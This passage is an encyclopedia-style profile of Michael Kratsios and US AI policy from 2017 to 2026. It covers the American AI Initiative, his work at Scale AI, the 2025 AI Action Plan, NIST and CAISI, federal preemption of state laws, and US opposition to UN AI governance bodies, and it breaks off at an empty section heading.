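# Michael Kratsios on American AI dominance and AI safety

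## Career and first-term AI policy, 2017–2024

Michael Kratsios (born 1986) is an American political adviser and businessman who has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) since March 2025. He was US Chief Technology Officer in Donald Trump's first term. Between the two Trump administrations, he was a managing director at Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI systems. He argues that American AI should lead the world in capability, use and standards, a goal the administration calls AI dominance, and he thinks that policy based on speculative dangers gets in the way.

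OSTP advises the president and coordinates science and technology policy across federal agencies. Its staff can draft strategies and, with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set the research priorities that agencies follow in their budgets. They cannot regulate companies, and Congress decides what the agencies may spend. The director also does not control staffing elsewhere in government. In 2025 a senator asked Kratsios whether he would oppose firing AI experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. He replied that OSTP has no hiring power over other agencies (Senate Commerce Committee, *Democratic Questions for the Record*, 2025).

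The Chief Technology Officer works inside OSTP and is one of its associate directors, according to an ethics letter on file with the Office of Government Ethics (2025). OSTP was small in Kratsios's time. Senator Brian Schatz put its staff at 35 in July 2017, compared with 135 under the previous administration, and at 58 by April 2019. More than half of the first-term staff were fellows or on loan from elsewhere. His position and the office's size matter for judging his record because other people signed the main AI documents of those years. The president signed the executive order, and the OMB director signed the guidance on regulation.

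Kratsios opposes the safety framing, which treats preventing harm from AI, including severe or still hypothetical harm, as the central aim of AI policy. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". "Safety" can mean product reliability, such as whether a self-driving car brakes in time. It can also mean national security, such as whether a hostile state can steal an AI system or use one to attack a power grid. Or it can mean severe risk, where AI helps to cause a catastrophe or escapes human control. An official can be strict about reliability and security and still regard talk of AI escaping human control as a distraction.

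After earning a politics degree at Princeton, Kratsios became chief financial officer of Clarium Capital, one of the investor Peter Thiel's firms, and later a principal at Thiel Capital and Thiel's chief of staff. He worked on Trump's transition after the 2016 election and joined the White House in March 2017 as deputy chief technology officer. The top post was empty, so he led the technology work for more than two years before the Senate confirmed him as Chief Technology Officer in August 2019. From July 2020 he was also acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. According to ExecutiveGov's *Michael Kratsios Nominated by White House for OSTP Director*, this made him the Pentagon's third-ranking official, in charge of its research and of DARPA, its advanced projects agency. He left both jobs in January 2021.

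### The American AI Initiative

Trump launched the American AI Initiative on February 11, 2019, with the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019). Kratsios led it. Kratsios (2019), in *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum*, sorted it into five lines of action:

- federal investment in AI research
- wider access to federal data
- fewer barriers to innovation, through regulatory guidance and technical standards
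- training for workers
- an international environment that favours American AI

Kratsios was already describing the whole effort in 2019 as "our strategy to ensure American dominance in artificial intelligence". In *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, Kratsios (2025) presented the July 2025 AI Action Plan as a continuation of those first steps.

Most of the order consists of instructions to agencies. Agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets and report each year which programs this covered and what they would spend. Every agency had to review its data and models for material that outside researchers could use. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, NASA and several others had to give AI work priority on their high-performance computers. Agencies that award educational grants had to consider AI a priority in existing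 fellowship and service programs. The president's national security adviser had 120 days to produce a plan, possibly classified, for protecting American AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

Two more tasks were due within 180 days. NIST had to plan federal work on technical standards, and it published the plan on August 9, 2019, one day early. OMB had to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI, and it issued the final guidance about fifteen months late.

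The order brought no new money. Trump told agencies to give AI higher priority within the budgets Congress gave them, "subject to the availability of appropriations". That September, Kratsios announced that the 2020 budget included nearly $1 billion for non-defence AI research, the first such count made agency by agency. He put the Pentagon's more visible AI programs at nearly another billion, and said the government had spent a billion on all AI research in 2016, defence included. These figures suggest that spending roughly doubled, but the comparison is loose because part of the defence spending is classified and the 2016 figure predates the careful count. The growth also cannot be credited to an order that was only seven months old. In February 2020 the White House promised in a fact sheet to double investment in key "Industries of the Future", but this was part of a budget proposal that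 Congress was free to ignore. Congress did write the Initiative itself into law that year.

The order covers product reliability and national security but not severe risk. Trump wanted fewer obstacles to "safe testing and deployment" and standards that would make systems harder to attack.

### Guidance on regulation, and a quarrel with Brussels

The White House published draft principles for regulating AI in January 2020. OMB's director signed the final version, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), on November 17, two weeks after Trump lost the election. It was addressed to all federal agencies and covered AI outside government, but only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform specialised tasks.

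Of the ten principles, public participation, scientific integrity, and coordination between agencies are good practice in any rulemaking. Five others concern public trust, fairness, disclosure, flexibility, and safety and security. The two on risk assessment and on benefits and costs matter most, because they set the test for when to regulate.

An agency first had to name the problem, such as a market failure or a threat to privacy, and check whether existing rules or private action already dealt with it. It should consider a new rule only if federal regulation still looked necessary. It then had to estimate the benefits and costs of each alternative, in money where possible. The agency was to compare an AI system with whatever the system would replace. A diagnostic program that misses some tumours should presumably be allowed if doctors without it miss more. If there was nothing to compare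 the system with, the agency still had to weigh the risks and costs of doing without it. Vought forbade a "precautionary approach" that would hold AI to "an impossibly high standard", and wrote that "it is not necessary to mitigate every foreseeable risk".

Agencies could leave a technology alone or use milder measures, such as sector-specific guidance, pilot programs with waivers from existing rules, and voluntary standards. Vought also noted that agencies could in some circumstances use their authority against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws", an early form of preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state law.

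The principle on safety and security covers product reliability and national security in some detail. Vought told agencies to promote systems that "operate as intended", to examine how well those systems protect information, and to consider how bad actors might exploit them. He mentioned severe risk only briefly, in a technical appendix, where he acknowledged that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", a fair short description of what AI safety researchers call the alignment problem. Vought treated it as a form of the ordinary risk of delegating decisions, for which "existing approaches to risk continue to be relevant", though he allowed that some kinds of AI might strain those approaches. For high-risk uses, he suggested that agencies consider back-up systems and methods of "capability control".

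This is a sensible test for a car or a medical scanner, and arguably a better one than demanding perfection from machines while tolerating much worse from people. It is less useful for severe risks. A cost-benefit analysis can in principle include a small chance of an enormous loss, but there is no record from which to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster. The restriction to narrow AI also excludes the general-purpose systems that most of the worry is about.

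The guidance had little time to take effect, because agencies' plans for applying it were not due until May 2021, four months into Joe Biden's presidency. In *M-21-06* (2021), the Department of Energy said only that it "has no information" in response. One department's answer under a new president is weak evidence of how the others responded, but it shows that a memorandum has little power to compel agencies.

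Kratsios publicly defended the same approach against the European Union, which released a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020. A day later, at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he complained that the Europeans "clumsily" sorted all AI into high-risk and not high-risk. Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe’s AI Principles Clumsy* (2020) quotes him as wanting a "spectrum" instead, with rules that are "risk-based and use-based and sector-specific". He argued that a drone and a diagnostic tool need different regulation, and that a single list of duties for everything labelled high-risk would suit neither. He also said that some AI technologies "will require heavy regulatory scrutiny" and that the United States was prepared to provide it.

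Analysts who spoke to Nextgov were unpersuaded. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade association, pointed out that a white paper is not yet a regulatory framework, and that American regulators draw similar lines, as when the Food and Drug Administration applies special procedures to software in medical devices. Agustin Huerta of the technology company Globant thought the Americans were too preoccupied with leading the industry and not concerned enough with protecting citizens from bias. He added that the United States lacked the general data regulation that AI rules would have to build on.

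Kratsios had the stronger argument on the narrow point. CSIS's *Europe's Strategy for AI Regulation* made the same objection, warning that many moderately risky systems would fall under rules meant for dangerous ones, though it called the white paper promising in other respects. Huerta's complaint is harder to answer. Sector-specific regulation works where a sector has a regulator with suitable powers, but no agency is responsible for filling gaps that run across all sectors, as with personal data.

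### The OECD principles and the Global Partnership on AI

In his first term Kratsios also backed two international agreements on AI. On May 22, 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that does not include China. All 36 members signed, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD (2019) announced them as the first intergovernmental guidelines on AI, meant to ensure that systems are "robust, safe, fair and trustworthy". The HR Policy Association's *OECD Releases Recommendations for Responsible Stewardship of Artificial Intelligence* lists all five:

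- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The principles are not legally binding, as VentureBeat noted at the time. Fortune (2019) called them "mostly fluffy stuff" but thought it better that the United States had joined, and saw Kratsios's influence in the decision.

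Kratsios spoke at the OECD in Paris the day before the principles were adopted, and his speech contains most of the case he would make for years afterwards. The text is in *Referenced in g7 oecd talk Executive Order 13859*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people. He warmly welcomed the principles, described them as serving "innovative, safe, and trustworthy" AI, and praised their call for light-touch policy. He then argued against regulating early, saying that a rush into "onerous and duplicative regulations" would give authoritarian governments the advantage. He said countries should avoid "speculating too much on perceived harms that have not come to fruition" and make policy from facts and clear evidence, and that the only way to gather that evidence "is to allow innovation in the first place".

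The argument depends on that last step, which describes reasonably well how regulators learn about ordinary products. For example, a device misreads scans, somebody counts the errors, and a rule follows. But the step assumes that early failures will be visible and that society can recover from them. People who worry about severe risk doubt this, and Kratsios did not address their doubt in Paris.

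The second agreement took longer. In December 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, reported that the proposal was modeled on the UN's climate panel, which builds scientific consensus and recommends responses. The other leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies came to support the idea, but the Trump administration held out. Omaar, in *U.S. Global Leadership on AI a Welcome Development*, attributes the administration's resistance to a fear that European allies would use the forum to push for aggressive regulation without clear evidence of harm.

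In May 2020 the United States joined the body after all, which had by then become the Global Partnership on AI. Kratsios explained the change to the Associated Press in an interview carried by LatestLY. He said American negotiators had pressed hard to establish that the group would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body". The Partnership could study questions and make recommendations, but it could not bind governments or regulate companies.

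Kratsios's other reason for joining the G7 artificial intelligence pact was China. According to the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, he conceded that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but considered this one important as a check on China's use of AI for surveillance. He had made a similar appeal to Europeans at a technology conference in Portugal in November 2019, asking for solidarity against Beijing's "authoritarian" aims in AI and 5G networks (MeriTalk, 2019).

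So the cooperation Kratsios accepted was among democracies, on shared values and research, with China as the common adversary and no power to make rules for American firms. On this reading, his 2025 UN speech rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025) is less of a reversal than it looks. The position had a weakness that was already visible in 2020, because denying the Partnership the power to make rules did not stop other governments from regulating on their own. Kay Mathiesen, a computer ethicist at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press that American companies operate worldwide and might have to follow rules written by the rest of the G7 whether or not Washington took part.

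### Scale AI and the conflict-of-interest criticism

Kratsios joined Scale AI in March 2021, two months after leaving government, and stayed until January 2025. The company mainly labelled and curated the examples that AI models learn from. For many purposes, people first have to mark up these examples, for instance by outlining the pedestrians in a street photograph or grading a chatbot's answers. Scale's customers included Google, Meta, OpenAI, General Motors and the US military. Scale also evaluated finished models, and in 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI office picked it to develop tests for large language models.

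Kratsios was managing director and head of strategy at Scale AI, though his day-to-day work there is less clear. At his confirmation in 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell asked about allegations that Scale had underpaid contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere, and had exposed some to disturbing images without safeguards. He answered three times that he "did not work on the part of the business" that dealt with them.

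His financial disclosure, reproduced in ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*, lists $751,000 in salary and bonus from Scale, capital gains of $1 million to $5 million on its shares, and vested stock options worth $1 million to $5 million. When he left, he gave up his unvested options but kept the vested ones, with seven years to exercise them. He therefore returned to government with a direct stake in an AI company that sold to the Pentagon. In his next annual filing, Kratsios (2026) listed only a retirement plan and a health savings account as continuing arrangements with Scale, which suggests that he had disposed of the options.

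The fullest statement of the criticism is *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence in the executive branch. The report describes Kratsios's years with Thiel, Scale's client list and Scale's lobbying, which cost $340,000 in 2021, $1.17 million in 2022 and $860,000 in each of the next two years, much of it spent on the annual defence bill. The group adds that Scale has won seven Defense Department contracts worth $12.3 million in total during Trump's second term.

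Those facts establish an interest and a network, but they do not include any decision by Kratsios that favoured Scale, and OSTP does not award Pentagon contracts. The broader worry remains that a man who made millions from the growth of the AI industry now advises the president on how lightly to regulate it, and selling stock options would not change where he learned the business. Kratsios came closest to addressing this in a written answer to senators in 2025, more than a year before the group published its profile. Asked how he would keep federal research independent of officials' private interests, he said he would "uphold conflict-of-interest guidelines" and promote transparency.

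## The AI Action Plan and the case against safety-centred regulation, 2025 to January 2026

In the first week of his second term, Trump rescinded Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the main federal policy on AI. On January 23, 2025, he signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Kratsios was not yet in office, as the Senate confirmed him two months later.

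Biden's order gave guidance on managing AI risks, and some experts thought it did too little to regulate the technology, according to Government Technology. Its most demanding provision required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government, and that duty ended with the order. The rest was mostly instructions to agencies, whose work did not end immediately. Officials had to review what agencies had done under Biden and suspend or revise anything that conflicted with the new policy, according to the summary in *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. They also had 180 days to write an action plan.

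On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

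Much of the institute's work continued under the new name. It had signed testing agreements with AI companies and evaluated models, and NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing and said it would stay within NIST. But Lutnick narrowed the range of risks it would examine. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted evaluations to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. That wording leaves little room for dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated.

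### What the Action Plan contains

OSTP led the development of the AI Action Plan and oversees its implementation, according to the House Science Committee (2026), so the plan can be attributed to Kratsios more directly than the repeal or the renaming can. His office received more than 10,000 public comments in the seven weeks to March 15. In the announcement by the White House (2025), he said the volume reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI".

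*AI in every home*, an analysis from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, counts about 755 comments on the plan from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals. Nearly all the individuals worried that training AI models infringes copyright. Organisations often asked for a national privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses. The plan contains no copyright guidance, privacy legislation or guardrails of this kind. It did more to meet commenters' requests on AI education, energy supply and cooperation between government and industry.

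The administration published the plan on July 23, 2025. The plan is advice without the force of law, but Trump signed three executive orders the same day that bind agencies on ideological bias in the AI the government buys, permits for data centres, and exports. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers regulation, research, adoption and the workforce. The second covers infrastructure, including the electricity grid and chip factories. The third, on diplomacy and security, combines exports of the American AI stack with tighter controls on what adversaries can obtain.

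Five of the recommended actions bear most directly on regulation:

- OSTP would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI.
- OMB would work with agencies to revise or repeal such rules.
- Officials would review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation".
- Agencies with AI money to award would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate", and could limit funding where state rules might make it less effective.
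- The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work.

The plan gives standards a larger role than this list suggests. NIST would bring together companies, researchers and public bodies to develop national standards for fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. It would also remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many of the commenting organisations wanted the government to keep or extend.

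The AI Action Plan says that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but also that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent" laws. Earlier in July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The IAPP analysts thought the funding condition went about as far towards a moratorium as the administration could go without Congress.

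### Safety research and testing in the plan

The plan still includes much of what AI safety researchers work on. The administration conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It proposed a research program under the Pentagon's DARPA to study interpretability (why a model produces a given output), methods of control, and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail. The stated reason is that the armed forces cannot easily use a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. A safety researcher might want the same program to find out whether a model is pursuing goals its developers never intended.

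The plan's innovation pillar presents model evaluation as a way to measure reliability. NIST would write guidelines for agencies that test their own systems, and regulators would explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. The security pillar presents it as a defence against severe harm. CAISI would lead tests of how useful frontier models are for cyberattacks and for making chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. The administration's reason was that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Developers would take part as partners, and the plan would not require them to submit a model or to hold one back after a bad result.

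The plan is strictest on biosecurity. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to use suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA that screen orders and verify customers. The administration wanted this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". OSTP would bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data about potentially malicious customers.

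Outside groups that care about AI risk responded fairly warmly to this part of the plan. LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed the recommendations on interpretability, standards and evaluation. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in its *White House Releases AI Action Plan* that the plan increased oversight "while maintaining a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations", but he objected to its treatment of state safeguards. The IAPP analysts, however, saw only "slight nods" towards the guardrails that commenters had requested.

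Carson's description is about right. The administration kept much of the research and testing, justified them on national-security grounds, and dropped the idea that developers of powerful models should have general safety duties. The plan covers weapons risks in detail, but it addresses the possibility that an AI system might escape human control only indirectly, through the research on control and predictability.

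### "Back to basics" at NIST

Kratsios was harsher than the plan. The day after its release, he told an audience at the Consumer Technology Association that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into "a safety model evaluation agency", according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He said "we kind of lost our way" once the institute there began running "x-risk evals", meaning tests for threats to humanity's existence, and that NIST needed "to go back to basics".

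The basics he meant were standards and metrology, the science of measurement. He argued that nobody yet knows how to measure an AI model well, so NIST should first establish sound methods. Industry could then agree on those methods and run "all the evals that they ever imagined", with different tests for different sectors. He repeated the argument to senators on September 10, 2025, in the hearing printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). He said people rush to ask what to evaluate, when the more important question is how to evaluate it.

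Kratsios gave a further reason at a House hearing on January 14, 2026, where he criticized "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models" (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). He argued that most businesses will use smaller models adapted to finance, health or farming and trained on data that was not used for the big models. He thought NIST would do more good by giving each of those users a reliable way to test their models.

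Kratsios has a point about method, since a test of unknown validity can give people false reassurance. But running evaluations is also part of how people learn to measure, and the plan he had just released called for frontier tests without waiting for the science to mature. His point about adapted models applies well to ordinary reliability, since a hospital cares whether its own system misreads its scans. It applies less well to weapons, because someone seeking help with a pathogen would presumably want the most capable general model available. He did not reconcile the two positions at either hearing.

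Kratsios also argues that measurement builds trust. When Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked about the government's role in reducing AI risks, he answered that people need to know somebody has tested a model before they will be comfortable using it. The plan similarly attributes slow adoption partly to distrust and to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". On this view, testing is worthwhile because it leads more people to use AI. Carson agrees that trust is needed, but concludes that the country needs safeguards as well as testing.

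Representative Zoe Lofgren pressed Kratsios about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had been generating sexual images of real people without their consent, including images of children, and federal agencies had a deal to use it. Kratsios said he had no part in procurement. He argued that misuse called for accountability, "not necessarily blanket restrictions on the use and development of that technology", and that agencies should remove employees who misused such tools. His answer addressed users' conduct, but Lofgren was asking whether the government should keep paying xAI before it had fixed the problem.

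NIST also needs staff to do the measuring. Representative Haley Stevens said the 2026 budget cut the agency's funding by $325 million and eliminated 500 laboratory jobs, and Subramanyam said the agency had fired more than 400 employees. Kratsios replied that he was "not familiar with the particular firings" and that agencies should "field the team that can best execute". He treated recruitment as a separate matter and said more than 35,000 people had shown interest in a new federal technology corps. In written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, he defended the wider research budget by noting that the president's 2026 proposal preserved AI and quantum programs.

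Kratsios does not control NIST's staffing, as he had told senators earlier in 2025. Still, he had called the "very hard science" of model evaluation his "number one priority" for the agency, and he never explained how it could do more of that science with fewer people. He was also noncommittal about CAISI's future. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked in writing whether he would support putting the centre into law, he promised to work with her on legislation concerning NIST. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House hearing, warned that it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency for the same long-term job. Kratsios praised CAISI's work on standards but did not say whether Congress should make the centre permanent.

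### Sector-specific rules and hypothetical harms

Kratsios told both committees, as he had argued in 2020, that AI should be regulated according to its use, by the agencies that already oversee each field. In 2020 the EU had only a white paper to point to, but it had since passed the AI Act. He called the Act "a terrific example of a mistake", a "one-size-fits-all" regime that leaves a country with less innovation.

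The label is loose, because the European law also sets different duties for different uses according to risk. His argument about expertise is stronger, since a car regulator knows more about braking than a general AI office would. Senator John Hickenlooper asked about a problem that falls between sectors, whether the public can tell that AI made a video. Kratsios agreed that the government should fund research on identifying such content, but he did not propose a rule. He gave a similar answer in January, when Representative Bill Foster asked for common standards for how AI agents deal with one another in commerce. Kratsios said that NIST could help and that his team had just been discussing it. He seems willing to fill gaps between sectors with research and with voluntary standards, which work only if companies choose to follow them.

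Kratsios also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which an agency relaxes specific rules so that companies can test a product under supervision and regulators can learn from the results. He cited a drone pilot program from Trump's first term, which he said produced the data aviation officials needed to write a rule for flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to apply the idea to AI through a program based in OSTP, with two-year waivers for applicants who took responsibility for reducing health and consumer risks. Kratsios supported the principle but told Cantwell that the agencies would decide on waivers. The drone program is a good example for his side, though it involved a hazard that regulators could contain and observe.

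OSTP also looked for rules to remove. In September 2025 it issued the request for information promised in the Action Plan, asking which federal regulations hinder AI. Kratsios agreed to send senators a summary of the results. At the January hearing he presented the request as progress but named no regulation that the responses had identified. The request was also one-sided, because companies could describe rules that slowed them down, while patients and job applicants had no obvious place to describe harm from the lack of a rule. The office already knew from the earlier round of comments that many organisations wanted guardrails too.

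Representative George Whitesides asked Kratsios about recursive self-improvement, the kind of risk that fits sector rules least. In this process, AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, possibly faster than people can follow. Kratsios said the government should fund researchers who study it. He then made his most direct statement against the safety framing, saying that "attempting to regulate hypothetical harms that have not been proven" could "do more harm than good". Whitesides answered, "We'll see." Representative Don Beyer later added that "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow".

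Kratsios did at least prioritise some of that research. His office and OMB listed interpretability, controllability and adversarial robustness among the government's research priorities for the 2027 budget. But his own plan doesn't fully follow his objection to regulating unproven harms. The administration wanted screening of DNA orders enforced because AI "could create new pathways" to dangerous pathogens, although nobody had yet used AI to cause a disaster with one. It evidently accepts that some harms are too serious to wait for. Kratsios would need to explain why loss of control is different. He could argue that it is less likely or that nobody knows what rule would help, but he gave neither reason.

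### State laws and the promised federal framework

Kratsios wants federal law to override much state regulation of AI because of the cost of complying with different state laws. A company selling nationwide may have to comply with 50 sets of rules. He told senators that large technology firms have "armies of lawyers" and can manage, but a start-up cannot, so a patchwork of laws meant to restrain big companies ends up protecting them. He argues that innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty", which only Congress and the executive branch together can provide.

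The argument is plausible, since much of the cost of compliance does not shrink with the size of the firm, although Kratsios offered no figures. It supports a uniform rule but gives little reason to prefer a permissive one, because a strict federal law would end the patchwork just as well.

Senator Gary Peters asked who would decide whether a state's law was "prudent" or "unduly restrictive" under the Action Plan. Kratsios said the agencies that award the money would decide. Peters then asked him to promise that Michigan would not lose funds over its laws against AI-generated sexual exploitation and political deepfakes. Kratsios said he had "no control over the budgets of individual agencies" and suggested that Peters raise it with the relevant secretaries.

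Trump went further in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws. Lofgren said it directed the Justice Department to sue states and threatened to withhold billions of dollars in broadband funding. She thought it was unconstitutional and quoted Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, as saying that an executive order "can't preempt state legislative action". A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had written to Congress in November to oppose preemption. Obernolte was more sympathetic to the order. He wanted the federal government to first define its own area of regulation and leave states free to regulate outside it, and he took the order as an acknowledgement that this required Congress.

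Kratsios said the order assigned him and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, to prepare legislation for a national framework. He said their proposal could not override otherwise lawful state measures on child safety, AI computing and data infrastructure, or state governments' own use of AI. This partly answers Peters, at least on child exploitation. But Kratsios described these exemptions as limits on the future bill and did not say whether they also protected states from lawsuits or lost funding in the meantime.

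Beyer asked what part of the Constitution let the director of OSTP overrule state legislatures. Kratsios replied that the job belonged to the commerce secretary, who would consult him. Asked whether he would have a say in the criteria for an "onerous" law, he said that was "a process to be determined". The order also targets state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", and Representative Valerie Foushee asked how he would determine the truth. He referred her three times to an OMB memo, but that memo concerns the models that federal agencies buy, so it does not settle which state laws the government should challenge.

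Lofgren's main complaint was that the administration was moving against state protections before Congress had anything to replace them. This is a problem for Kratsios's own argument, because a start-up that must guess whether a Colorado law will survive a federal lawsuit has less certainty than one that has to obey it. Beyer noted that Congress had passed only one of the many bipartisan proposals from a House task force on AI, the Take It Down Act, which covers non-consensual sexual images.

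Cruz had published an outline for national legislation in September that included limits on state rules. The framework Trump had ordered had still not been written at the time of the January hearing. Kratsios presented no text and did not say what the framework would require of AI developers. He told Obernolte that he expected to work with Congress on "a viable solution" over the following weeks and months.

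## Rejecting global AI governance at the UN and in New Delhi, September 2025 to February 2026

Kratsios took his case against the safety framing abroad in September 2025, as the United Nations was starting two new bodies on AI. The General Assembly had created both by consensus a month earlier, so the United States had not blocked them. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, welcomed the decision because they think AI governance "transcends borders and demands collective action", but Kratsios disagrees with both claims.

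### What the UN set up

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, no more than two from the same country, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities and risks and publish one report a year. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

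The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, where governments, companies and researchers compare approaches and the co-chairs write a summary. Neither body can make rules, inspect a company or penalise a country, and both deal only with non-military AI. The co-chairs of the second meeting, in 2027, have the most ambitious task, which is to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance.

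Some of the people behind the Dialogue want more than a discussion forum. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the report that proposed the Dialogue recommended that it work towards a multilateral governance framework. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman had gone further and called for a regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Officials in Washington could reasonably question whether the Dialogue was meant to remain a discussion forum.

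### The Security Council speech

Kratsios cites a speech by Vice President J.D. Vance as the precedent for his position. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). The United States did not sign the summit's declaration. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting Europe's precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", which lets people try a new technology without asking first.

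On September 24, Kratsios addressed the UN Security Council. According to the UN transcript, he rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally, and called "social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that endanger progress. He argued that excessive regulation encourages centralisation, which makes AI easier to use for "tyranny and conquest".

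Kratsios acknowledged that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and reinforce systems of political control, but he proposed to deal with these dangers through American law and trade. Under his proposal, American AI would become a "global gold standard", and allies would use it to build their own "sovereign" AI systems with help from a new export program.

Nine months earlier, the United States had taken nearly the opposite position in the same chamber. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Ministerial-level briefing on artificial intelligence (AI)* in December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the Council should help set, update and "eventually enforce" international norms on AI. He also pointed to a network of national AI safety institutes that the United States had launched the month before. Kratsios kept Blinken's aim of spreading AI to more countries but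 dropped the norms and the enforcement. Blinken had asked for more than the UN later created, since neither new body has enforcement power.

The administration was not quite as united as Kratsios's speech suggests. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that Trump had told the Assembly a day earlier that he wanted an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons, and hoped the UN could "play a constructive role". The State Department told NBC it would promote "international AI governance approaches" that encourage innovation and reflect American values. Together, these statements allow international cooperation on American terms, but no UN authority over AI.

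Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told NBC that Kratsios had misrepresented the plan. He said the UN was not attempting "top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign states. Gill was right about the new bodies, but Kratsios was more accurate about what some governments wanted. Panama's foreign minister had asked the Council for an international regulatory framework, and China's vice foreign minister wanted the UN to play the central role.

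Kratsios's supporters saw the speech as a defence of self-government. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised him for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy. Some people who favour international cooperation also doubt the UN's competence. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams" and struggle to keep up with AI. This is a good reason not to make the UN a regulator, but a weaker reason to oppose a yearly report. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* warned that if an AI disaster happens, the United States may have no part in the agreements for dealing with it.

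On February 12, 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. An American diplomat demanded the recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday noted that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

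In their first year, the two bodies worked much as Gill had predicted. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. An OSTP adviser, Katie Strickland, even spoke at the first full Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, where she emphasised adoption and economic growth.

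### Fear, tyranny and entrenched incumbents

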